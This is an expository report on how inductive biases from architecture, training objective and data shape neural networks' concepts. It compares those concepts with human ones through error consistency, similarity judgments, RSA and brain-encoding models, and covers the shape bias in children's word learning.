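# Which Inductive Biases Make Machine Concepts Resemble Human Ones

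## What an inductive bias is and where a network gets one

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its experience equally well. Suppose someone shows a learner a blue ball, calls it a "dax", and then brings out a red ball and a blue cube. The red ball is also a dax if the word refers to shape, but the blue cube is if it refers to colour. Seeing more blue balls wouldn't help, because they fit both rules, so the learner's choice has to depend on something besides the evidence. Young children who hear a new name for an object mostly extend it to other objects of the same shape.

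In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues gave artificial neural networks nearly the same problem. Each training image held a simple figure such as a square or an ellipse, and colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough to name the class. In the test images, the four no longer changed together. All three types of network relied on colour, and their answers matched a colour rule close to 100% of the time. Two of them matched every other rule only 33.3% of the time, which is chance with three classes, while the third also relied a little on size and shape. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to simplicity. A colour rule takes less to describe than a shape rule, and far more settings of a network's internal numbers implement it, so training is more likely to end at one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*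 (2023) uses the word "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature, as opposed to how well the feature predicts the answer.

Ordinary testing can fail to show which rule a network has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small network that learned to tell stars from moons and did well on new images of the same kind, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters controlled for where the figures appeared in the image. The network had learned to use location instead of shape. Location and shape still went together in the ordinary test images, so either rule could have produced a high score.

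*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) gives two traditional signatures of an inductive bias. It allows inferences that go beyond the training data, and it limits which relations between input and output the learner can pick up. For example, a learner with a shape bias calls the red ball a dax even though it has never seen a red one. The same bias makes it slow or unable to learn a word for blue things.

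A bias can prevent a learner from acquiring a concept or only slow it down. *How to Shift Bias* separates exclusive biases, which rule some concepts out, from preferential ones, which enough evidence can overturn. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes much the same distinction between hard and soft biases, and argues for the soft kind, which leaves every solution possible but favours some. A learner with a soft bias may miss a concept after a thousand examples and still learn it after a million, so a failure to learn is hard to interpret without knowing how much evidence the learner had.

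### Why no learner can do without one

The red ball and the blue cube from earlier can each be a dax or not, which makes four possibilities. If all four are equally likely, a learner that answers "ball yes, cube no" gets both right in one, both wrong in another, and one right in each of the other two. It averages 50%, as does every other pair of answers. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the general result, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s. They explain that every learner scores 50% on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. The underlying worry goes back at least to David Hume, who asked in 1748 what could justify expecting past patterns to continue without already assuming that they will.

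Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no free lunch theorem does not show that each kind of problem needs its own tailored bias, though people often cite it for that. The theorem averages over every possible labelling, and nearly all of those are noise. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Of all strings of a given length, at most about one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real data sets compress a great deal. Networks also tend towards simplicity. Even randomly initialised language models favour simple sequences, and convolutional networks designed for images generalised well on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks.

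A broad preference for simplicity may therefore do much to help a network generalise. If Scimeca and colleagues are right, this same bias also led their networks to favour colour, so a bias can be excellent for generalising and still lead a network to categorise the world differently from a child.

A standard theorem that Wilson uses puts numbers on what a well-placed preference buys. For a rule $h$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

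$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is the rule's error rate on $n$ training examples, $R(h)$ is its expected error rate on new ones, and $P(h)$ is its weight before training. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule with an initial weight of $2^{-100}$ has an expected error rate on new examples at most 6 percentage points higher than its training error rate. For an initial weight of $2^{-10000}$, the margin is 59 points, which gives no useful guarantee for a yes-or-no question.

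The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover a learner that has seen only blue balls and is then shown a red one. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, stress that once the source changes, we can't conclude anything about performance without further assumptions about how the old and new situations are related. Most comparisons between human and machine concepts involve new cases from a different source.

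### The networks and their training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The weights usually start out random, and training gradually adjusts them over many examples to improve some score. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections, which training does not change.

In a convolutional network, small filters slide across the image, each responding to the same local pattern wherever it appears. Wilson describes building one from a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, by deleting the long-range connections and forcing the remaining ones to share weights. If a ball moves to the left of the image, the filters' response moves left with it, a property called translation equivariance. A vision transformer has a softer bias, with far less of this property built in. It cuts the image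 into square patches and learns from the data which patches to relate to which. Wilson reports that trained vision transformers can still end up more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks, whose hard constraint is undermined by sampling errors in practice.

The other choice is what to train on. In supervised learning, every image comes with a label, and the network learns to produce it. Self-supervised learning takes its signal from the data itself. One method trains the network to reconstruct an image after compressing it through a narrow layer. Another trains it to give similar internal codes to two distorted copies of one image, and a third does the same for video frames close together in time. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) prefer self-supervised methods as models of early vision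 because infants get no labels for objects until they begin to understand language.

### Four places where a bias can enter

A network's architecture can produce useful features before the network learns anything. Pandey and colleagues ran convolutional networks in a digital twin, or virtual copy, of a chamber where chicks had been raised with a single object in view. They then trained a simple classifier to tell that object from another using the network's activity, and tested it on new viewpoints. With entirely random weights, so that the features came only from the architecture, networks with 10 layers reached 60.1% accuracy and those with 34 layers reached 76.1%, compared with 50% for chance.

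The training objective is another source of inductive bias. In the same study, networks with the same 18-layer architecture learned from the same images under five self-supervised objectives. Their scores for generalising to new views ranged from 68.5% for a method based on reconstruction to 82.6% for SimCLR, which matches distorted copies of an image.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, studied the visual diet, meaning the images or video a learner receives, using a test close to the dax problem. They measured which of 16 objects, four shapes in four colours, a vision transformer represented as similar. The untrained network grouped them by colour. After training on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before birth, its later layers grouped them by shape,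 even though it had never seen any of the objects. More waves made the effect stronger. The main comparison is between a trained network and an untrained one, so it shows the joint effect of the waves and the training objective.

The learning schedule is the order in which experience arrives. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour improved as human vision does from birth to age 25. A control network received the same levels of image quality in shuffled order. The network trained in developmental order chose by shape more often than the control, especially in the middle and later stages of training.

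One generally can't tell where a bias came from by looking at the bias alone. Goyal and Bengio point out that an engineer can make a network insensitive to an object's position either by building in convolutions or by training it on shifted copies of every image.

### Whether data counts as a bias

That last example is hard to fit into definitions of inductive bias. *How to Shift Bias* defines bias as every factor, except the input data, that influences which concept the learner selects. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) also describes bias as a preference "independent of the observed data", but its list of deep learning's biases includes training curricula and data augmentation, the practice of adding distorted copies of examples to a training set. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explicitly includes manipulations of the training data. Conversely,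 Goyal and Bengio suggest thinking of built-in structure as "training data in disguise", since more data can make up for weaker built-in assumptions.

It makes sense to exclude data from the definition of an inductive bias, because a bias determines which generalisation a learner prefers among those that fit its experience equally well. If that experience were part of the bias, there would be nothing left for the generalisations to fit. But training also changes the learner. Feinman (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, treats the shape bias as something a network can acquire and then use when learning the next word.

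In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give perhaps the cleanest demonstration, because their first batch of data contains nothing visual and so cannot teach the network what things look like. They trained a vision transformer to fill in missing symbols in strings of nested brackets, using 1% of the training budget. They then discarded the parts specific to brackets and trained the network as usual on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The bracket training raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. A comparable warm-up on abstract fractal images gained about a third as much.

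The rest of this report therefore treats data as a possible source of bias rather than as a bias itself. Retinal waves, for example, are data while the transformer trains on them, and the preference for shape that they leave in its weights is a bias in everything it learns afterwards.

### Innate, early-developing and learned biases

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, offers the most workable definitions of "innate" and "learned". A cognitive system is innate if it is present and working at the infant's first informative encounter with the things it applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. Depth perception is innate by this definition in some animals. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes Eleanor Gibson's experiments with the visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently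 deep one on the other, both covered by invisible protective glass. Rats raised in darkness avoided the deep side the first time they saw it.

Cats reared in the same way walked onto both sides at first. They began to avoid the deep side only as their vision improved over some days, although all their experience there had suggested it was safe. So the late appearance of an ability does not prove that it was learned. Human stereo vision is early-developing in this sense. It is absent at birth and most infants begin to show it between 10 and 20 weeks of age, but the timing alone does not show how much experience contributed.

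Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained. They would count as learning any functional change that results from experience. Spelke replies that this is too broad, since a concussion from a fall can change how someone thinks without any learning. Her own definition has trouble with learning before birth. If retinal waves trained a preference for shape into a brain, the preference would be innate by her test because it precedes any encounter with a visible object, even though a learning process produced it. She allows for something like this, since she suspects that the experiences that matter most before birth are ones the brain generates internally.

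A network's closest equivalent to an innate bias is one it shows before any training, such as the untrained transformer's grouping by colour. Pretraining is harder to classify, because the network is learning but a modeller may intend that learning to stand in for evolution or for the months before birth.

### Nativist and empiricist accounts of infant vision

Nativists hold that infants need rich innate structure to learn to see as they do, because a newborn's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to supply it. They disagree about what that structure is. The Gestalt psychologists proposed innate rules for organising what we see, and Irving Biederman proposed a stock of geometric building blocks. Spelke argues for six systems of "core knowledge", covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The object system represents objects as solid things that persist and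 move continuously. By Spelke's account, it is too abstract to distinguish a toy duck from a shoe, but it guides learning about both from the start. She takes its presence in distantly related animals as a sign that it is ancient.

Empiricists hold that general-purpose learning is enough because experience is richer than nativists suppose. Infants who move around and handle objects see a dense stream of connected views, and Pandey and colleagues argue that a learner can fit itself to that stream much as evolution fits a species to its surroundings. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that networks that learn from several views of a scene, with no built-in geometry, match people at perceiving three-dimensional shape. Few empiricists believe in a blank slate, however. Spelke notes that the classical empiricists granted infants innate senses and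 a capacity for association. The success of deep learning also does not show that association is most of what learning requires. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that AI systems embed their supervised learning in computational structures with rules of their own.

Nativists and empiricists can both test their claims on networks, provided the network does not have the answer built in. A convolutional network is weak evidence for empiricism because it can achieve a lot with random weights, which is why Pandey and colleagues chose transformers for their work on retinal waves. They describe transformers as generic learners without built-in knowledge of any domain. That seems fair for the architecture, but the training objective pulls together the codes of frames that fall within 300 milliseconds of each other. This amounts to assuming that the world changes slowly, and a nativist could reasonably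 count that assumption as innate.

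## Three senses in which a machine concept can resemble a human one

When comparing people with networks, we can define a concept as the ability to treat different things, including new ones, as the same kind of thing. Someone with the concept of a dog can recognise dogs of breeds they have never seen. This definition leaves out much that philosophers require of a concept, such as being able to reason with it, but experimenters can test for this ability in an infant, a chick or a network.

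A network's concept of a dog could resemble a person's by applying to the same things, so that both mistake the same foxes for dogs. It could also have the same relation to other concepts, such as being closer to the concept of a cat than to that of a truck. Or the network's internal activity when it processes a picture of a dog could predict the brain activity of someone looking at that picture. Any of these can hold without the others, and researchers measure them in different ways.

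### The same answers and the same errors

A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. An experimenter can check whether two systems share an extension by giving both the same images and counting how often they agree. But raw agreement is misleading when both are good at the task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, will still both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of the images.

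Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It scores every answer simply as right or wrong. If the two observers have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, the overlap to expect by chance is

$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

and error consistency is the observed overlap $c_{obs}$ in excess of this, as a share of the largest possible excess:

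$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. The chance overlap is 0.68. If the network misses half of the 20 images the person misses, both are right on 70 and both wrong on 10, so the observed overlap is 0.80 and $\kappa$ is 0.375. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the two accuracies are equal, $\kappa$ is the share of answers one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap, if it answered the rest independently.

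Geirhos and colleagues found an average consistency of 0.331 between people on 1,280 images in which an object's shape and texture pointed to different answers, and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Newer networks match people more closely, with values between 0.15 and 0.45 on *LAION-C* (2025), a test built for networks trained on huge collections of web images. People still generally resemble each other more than networks resemble them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found this for almost every network it tested on distorted images.

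Such figures are hard to compare across studies because $\kappa$ still depends on accuracy. If a person is right 95% of the time and a network 70% of the time, $\kappa$ is only 0.22 even when the network misses every image that the person misses. If one makes no errors and the other makes some, $\kappa$ is zero. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, which removes the dependence on the network's accuracy. They also found that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the typical difference between human-human and human-machine scores. The overall gap between people and machines remained when they reanalyzed earlier results, but many of the reported differences between networks did not.

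People also differ widely from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, ten people identified objects from silhouettes, and the consistency between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The measure records only whether an answer is right, so it does not distinguish a network that calls a dog a wolf from one that calls it a teapot. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out this limitation.

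### The same similarity structure

Similarity can be tested without names. In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and pick the one that belongs least. With a cat, a dog and a candelabra the choice is easy, while a knife, a table and a candelabra leave room for argument. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, gave networks the same task. They took the list of numbers $x_i$ that describes a network's activity for each image, usually from one of its last layers, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

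$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The most similar pair stays together and the remaining image is the network's odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which this matches the human choice, and guessing would give 33.3%. To predict how often people will choose each answer, instead of just the likeliest one, researchers can turn the similarities into probabilities. The probability that images $a$ and $b$ form the closest pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

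$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

The human choices in most of this work come from THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) gathered 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people online, using one image for each kind of object. Covering every possible triplet once would have taken 1.06 billion choices, so they fitted a model that describes each object by 66 numbers, for properties such as being colourful or related to animals, and used it to estimate the similarity of any pair. The collection is limited because its object kinds come from American English nouns and its still photographs lack the movement that infants and animals experience when they encounter objects.

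The 66-number model predicted about 64% of the choices in triplets held back from the fitting. No model could predict them all, because people disagree. If 60% of people pick the candelabra from some triplet, no model can be right about more than 60% of the answers to it. Hebart and colleagues put the noise ceiling, the best score a perfect model could reach given the variation in the data, at about 68%. A network that scores 50% is therefore about halfway from guessing to the ceiling.

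They also repeated some triplets to the same person and estimated a ceiling of 86% for predicting an individual's answers. The repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so people may have remembered their first answers. Even so, some of the disagreement that lowers the ceiling to 68% probably reflects stable differences between people, which no model of an average person can capture.

### Representational similarity analysis

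Odd-one-out choices concern three images at a time, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole pattern of similarities in two systems. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method because nobody knows which unit in a network should correspond to which spot in a brain. RSA does not require that mapping. It computes how dissimilar each system's responses to every pair of stimuli are, then correlates the two sets of dissimilarities. For activity patterns, a common measure of dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between the patterns. Dissimilarities can also come from behaviour, so RSA can compare a network with a brain or with people's judgments.

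Consider a made-up example with a dog, a cat, a car and a truck, which form six pairs:

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Network dissimilarity | Human rank | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| car–truck | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| dog–truck | 0.80 | 0.90 | 3 | 6 |
| cat–car | 0.85 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| dog–car | 0.90 | 0.70 | 5 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6 | 3 |

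Researchers often compare only the order of the dissimilarities, using Spearman's rank correlation. With $d$ as the difference between the two ranks of a pair and $n$ as the number of pairs,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{6 \times 35} = 0.43$$

Although the score is only 0.43, both systems separate animals from vehicles perfectly, with every pair within a category closer than every pair that crosses categories. They disagree only about which animal is most like which vehicle, where the network's order is the exact reverse of the human one. Few people would conclude from this that the network lacks the concept of a dog.

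The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the dissimilarities themselves, is 0.82 for the same numbers, because it depends mostly on the large gap between the categories. A model that contains only the division into animals and vehicles would assign one small dissimilarity to both pairs within a category and one large dissimilarity to the other four pairs. Its Spearman correlation with the human data is 0.83, almost twice the network's.

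Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, found that this can mislead researchers. In their simulated brain data, Spearman's correlation ranked two crude category models above the model that had generated the data. They recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau_A$, when some models predict ties. Of all pairs of dissimilarities, it is the share that both systems put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example, the network scores 0.20 and the category model 0.53. The category model still scores higher, as it should, because the network's finer distinctions are backwards. But a model that added finer distinctions at random would also average 0.53, so the category model gains nothing by leaving them out. With Spearman's correlation, such a model would average 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the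 category model.

An RSA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which correlation produced it and how well a model that encodes only the categories does on the same images. The score also depends on which images are tested. If they were all dogs and cats, the division between animals and vehicles would contribute nothing. Four images are also far too few, and the toolbox by Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 for one of its standard significance tests.

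The noise ceiling for RSA is a range. Nili and colleagues correlate each person's dissimilarities with the average over everyone, which gives an upper estimate because the average includes that person's own noise. Leaving that person out of the average gives a lower estimate. If the best model scores below this range, there is room for a better model. If it reaches the range but the ceiling is low, better measurements are needed before trying to improve the model. A good score may also depend on the particular people and images in a study. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) presents methods for estimating how well a result would generalize to new people and new images at once.

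RSA avoids having to match up individual units by leaving out what each one does. In its basic form, it also gives every unit equal weight. If a network represents the difference between dogs and wolves in a few units out of thousands, the rest can mask that difference.

### Activity that predicts brain recordings

Encoding models fit the correspondence that RSA avoids. Suppose that $X$ holds a network's activity for a set of images, with one row per image, and $Y$ holds the brain responses to the same images. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used the standard method, ridge regression, which looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

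$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a network may have thousands of units and an unconstrained fit would partly reproduce noise. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers fit the weights on some of the images and use them to predict the brain's responses to the others. The encoding score is the correlation between these predictions and the recorded responses.

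Fitting all those weights takes a lot of brain data, and much of it comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues (2022), in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, scanned eight people in 30 to 40 sessions each over a year. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, and measured these changes in cubes of tissue, called voxels, 1.8 millimetres across. Each person saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, and the full set contained 70,566 different ones. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds while the participant judged whether it had appeared before. Participants saw images up to three times, which lets researchers estimate the noise,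 and all eight people saw 1,000 of the same images.

The photographs come from COCO, a collection made for training computer vision systems. Hebart and colleagues note that it is dominated by 80 categories, such as giraffes and toilets, which often appear with the same other objects. THINGS also includes brain recordings for a broader range of objects, though from fewer people. Three people had fMRI scans while viewing 8,740 images of 720 kinds of object. Four others viewed 22,448 images of all 1,854 kinds during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields to track its activity over milliseconds.

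Encoding scores can vary widely with how researchers summarise them. One network in the study by Raugel and colleagues had an average correlation of only 0.09 across voxels but reached 0.45 in the best one. Many studies, including *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), divide each score by its noise ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.6 becomes 0.5. That study also tried every layer of each network and kept the best score, which may be high partly by chance. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, instead chose the best layer on one set of images and reported its score on another.

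An encoding model tests only whether a weighted sum of a network's features can predict brain activity. Features that don't help the prediction can get weights near zero, so a network could have many features that the brain lacks and still score well. Reweighting can also hide real differences between networks. Moreover, not all brain activity concerns concepts. Mehta and Bonner found that untrained networks match the earliest visual areas about as well as trained ones do, so a good match there is weak evidence of a shared concept.

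### Cases where the resemblances come apart

Suppose a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them. On ordinary photographs, both the network and people are nearly always right, so there are too few errors for error consistency to be informative. The similarities between its representations may also look human, because cows and sheep both stand in fields while cars and trucks are on roads. Its activity might also predict activity in brain areas that respond to scenery. The network could score well on all these measures until someone tested it with a cow on a beach or a field with no cow in it.

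In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether an image contained a closed outline among scattered line fragments. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. It also handled curved outlines and images without fragments. But its accuracy fell to around chance when the lines changed in width or colour, whereas people did just as well with white lines as with black ones.

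Funke and colleagues then trained a second network that could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow a whole outline. It still got close to 90% right, apparently because it could recognize open figures by a short line with a loose end. The first network, a ResNet-50, probably did not depend on this clue, since it succeeded on images where the clue was unreliable. The experiment therefore shows that the task did not require seeing whole outlines, but it does not show what the first network had learned. Funke and colleagues add that failing some of the new tests does not prove a network lacks the concept.

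A network can also match human similarity judgments but make different errors. For example, five animals might be evenly spaced in a row from an obvious dog to an obvious wolf, with a wolfish dog in the middle. A person and a network could agree about every distance in the row, giving a perfect RSA score, but the distances alone don't determine where to draw the line between dogs and wolves. If the person draws it after the third animal and the network draws it after the second, only the network misclassifies the middle one.

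Mehta and Bonner describe a more extreme case. Some networks trained to sort photographs into as few as eight broad classes matched human similarity judgments better than all the standard networks in the comparison. But a network with only eight possible answers cannot name a thousand kinds of object, as a person might. To find out which dogs it mistakes for wolves, a researcher would first have to train a classifier on its activity, and the errors would then depend partly on that classifier. Conversely, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately networks classify photographs and how well they predict odd-one-out choices.

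A network that predicts brain activity well doesn't necessarily make human-like errors either. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the brain, scored among the best on Brain-Score, a benchmark that partly measures how well networks predict neural activity. Geirhos and colleagues found that its error consistency with people was 0.066, no better than that of a plain ResNet-50. Its error consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

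*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) looked for such mismatches across 80 networks and 69 measures of resemblance to brains or behaviour. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, and some neural and behavioural scores were negatively correlated. The paper concludes that resemblance has several dimensions, assuming the measures are sound. The kind of noise Klein and colleagues found would also lower the correlations, so the low average probably exaggerates how separate the dimensions are.

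*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) found, however, that when two machines behave very similarly, their internal representations are usually similar too. This may not hold for a person and a machine, which have far less in common. In principle, even identical behaviour would not show that their representations are similar. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two programs that sort a list into the same order by different steps.

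### Making the comparison fair

Some apparent differences between people and networks come from the way researchers test them. An earlier study cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. Just before that point, a tiny further reduction lowered the share of people who were right by an average of 0.71. Recognition by computer vision systems fell by only 0.14 on the same crops, and the study concluded that they lacked features critical to human recognition. But the experimenters had selected those crops to be at the limit for people. When Funke and colleagues searched for crops at the limit for a network, its recognition fell by 0.99, which showed that the network was just as sensitive to small changes, but in different crops.

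Image sharpness has caused similar confusion. In a widely used benchmark for error consistency, people see each picture for a fifth of a second, while networks usually receive it in full detail. Imagen, an image generator that can also classify images, had the best reported score, 0.31, and earlier researchers suggested that learning to generate images might explain it. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. When they shrank the images the same way for an ordinary classifier, without retraining it, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the images raised it to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap to the consistency between people. Imagen's advantage was therefore largely an effect of resolution, not of its training objective. The eye and early visual processing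 also lose fine detail when a picture appears so briefly, so blurring arguably makes the test fairer.

Whether a network errs like a human also depends partly on the conditions under which the humans were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked people questions about images under several viewing conditions, including a brief glimpse and a guided search in which they knew what to look for. It compared each network's errors with those of people in each condition. The best matches reached a $\kappa$ of about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the rest in guided search.

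Funke and colleagues also warn against assuming that a task requires a mechanism because the mechanism helps with it. Earlier work found that small networks struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same, while a version with an attention mechanism succeeded, and concluded that feedback like the brain's was probably important. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, and it did well on all 23 problems in a standard set, including the same-different ones. It needed 28,000 examples, whereas the earlier study used a million. With only 1,000 examples, the same-different problems were still harder for it, but comparing that result with human performance would be unfair because people have a lifetime of visual experience.

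To find the cause of a difference, they advise isolating the suspected factor as far as possible and saying which others might have contributed. This is difficult with ready-made networks, which tend to differ in architecture, training objective and training images all at once. Mehta and Bonner therefore trained their own networks from scratch and varied only the labels, keeping the architecture, images and training settings the same.

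## The shape bias in children's word learning

The word "dax" comes from an experiment that Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published in 1988. They showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults a U-shaped piece of blue wood, about two inches across, and said it was a dax. They then presented other objects, each differing from the first in size, material or shape. Sometimes the experimenter held up one object and asked whether it was a dax, and sometimes she held up two and asked which one was, according to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*. Children and adults mostly extended the name to objects of the same shape, even ones that were much larger or made of sponge.

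This tendency to extend a new object name to things of the same shape is called the word-learning shape bias. It depended on the name, since children did not favour shape in the same way when the experimenters used no name and asked which object matched the first one or went with it.

In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues concede that the first experiments were too small and had too little statistical power by today's standards. Smith and several of her collaborators wrote this review, so it is not neutral, but it draws on thirty years of later experiments in which the bias appeared repeatedly. A child's vocabulary predicts the bias better than age does. Children who are late to talk do not show it in the same way as other children.

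### Names, kinds and things that "go together"

If children found shape more noticeable than colour or material, they should also have favoured it when no name was given. But asking which object "goes with" another is not necessarily asking about kinds, since a cup goes with a saucer but is a different kind of thing. Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, therefore added a question about kinds. They showed children in Israel an unfamiliar object and three others, one matching it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in material. Each child answered one type of question about four such sets. The table gives the average number of times, out of four, that children picked the shape match. Guessing would give 1.33.

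| Question, translated from Hebrew | 3-year-olds | 2-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Which one is also a patoo? | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Which one is of the same kind? | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Which one goes with this? | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Choose one of these. | 1.4 | 1.3 |

So children choose by shape even without hearing a new name if the question is about kinds, but they don't do so every time they have to choose. The three-year-olds' 1.9 for "goes with" was not reliably above chance, although with only 16 children per question the experiment could easily have missed a weak preference. In another experiment, three-year-olds used shape to decide which object shared a property with the first one, and did so more often when the property was relevant to the object's kind (2.7 out of four) than when it was not (2.0).

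### Substances, animals and tools

Shape is a poor guide to the meaning of words like "sand", and two-year-olds do not rely on it when they learn new words of this kind. *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings* describes experiments in which they heard new words for unfamiliar solid objects and unfamiliar non-solid substances. They extended the object words to things of the same shape, even in a different material and colour, but took the words for non-solids to name the substance. Grammar also affects what children attend to. According to Kucker and colleagues, English-speaking children who hear "a dax" go by shape even when the thing is non-solid, while those who hear "some dax" shift their attention to material only when it is non-solid.

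Children often go by more than shape when they extend the name of something that looks like an animal. If an object has eyes or shoes, English-speaking three-year-olds extend its name only to things that resemble it in several ways, including shape and texture. English-speaking two-year-olds still go by shape alone, but two-year-olds learning Japanese already use both shape and texture. Japanese uses different verbs to say where animate and inanimate things are, so children hear the distinction constantly. In one experiment, the object's only animal-like feature was four short pipe cleaners that could pass for limbs. Japanese-speaking children who heard the verb for animate things extended the object's name only to things that matched it in both shape and texture, while English-speaking children extended the name by shape.

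Experiments with tools have given conflicting results. In some, children as old as five named objects by shape even when function suggested a different name, while in others children as young as two went by function. Diesendruck and Bloom suggest that children's choices depend on whether the function looks intended. Almost anything absorbent can wipe up water, so a child who sees an object do this has little reason to think someone made it for that purpose. An object that paints four parallel lines at once is unlikely to do so by accident, and children named such objects by function. Experience also matters, since *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that even infants can learn to extend nouns by function if someone teaches them to.

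The bias is therefore a first guess about the name of an unfamiliar solid object that does not look alive and has no obvious purpose. It is a soft bias in the sense discussed earlier.

### Trained attention or beliefs about kinds

Linda Smith and her collaborators explain the bias by attention. Most of the nouns that children learn first, such as "ball" and "cup", name categories of similarly shaped things. Once a child has learned enough of these nouns, hearing "this is a …" automatically draws their attention to shape. In their account, children need no theory of what names are for, and the cues that trigger the habit may differ between languages. This explanation fits well with the bias's link to vocabulary size and with the differences between English and Japanese. It also doesn't depend on earlier research's assumption that solid things have count nouns and are grouped by shape, while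 non-solid things have mass nouns and are grouped by material. Samuelson and Smith (1999), in *Early noun vocabularies*, checked that assumption against the nouns children learn early.

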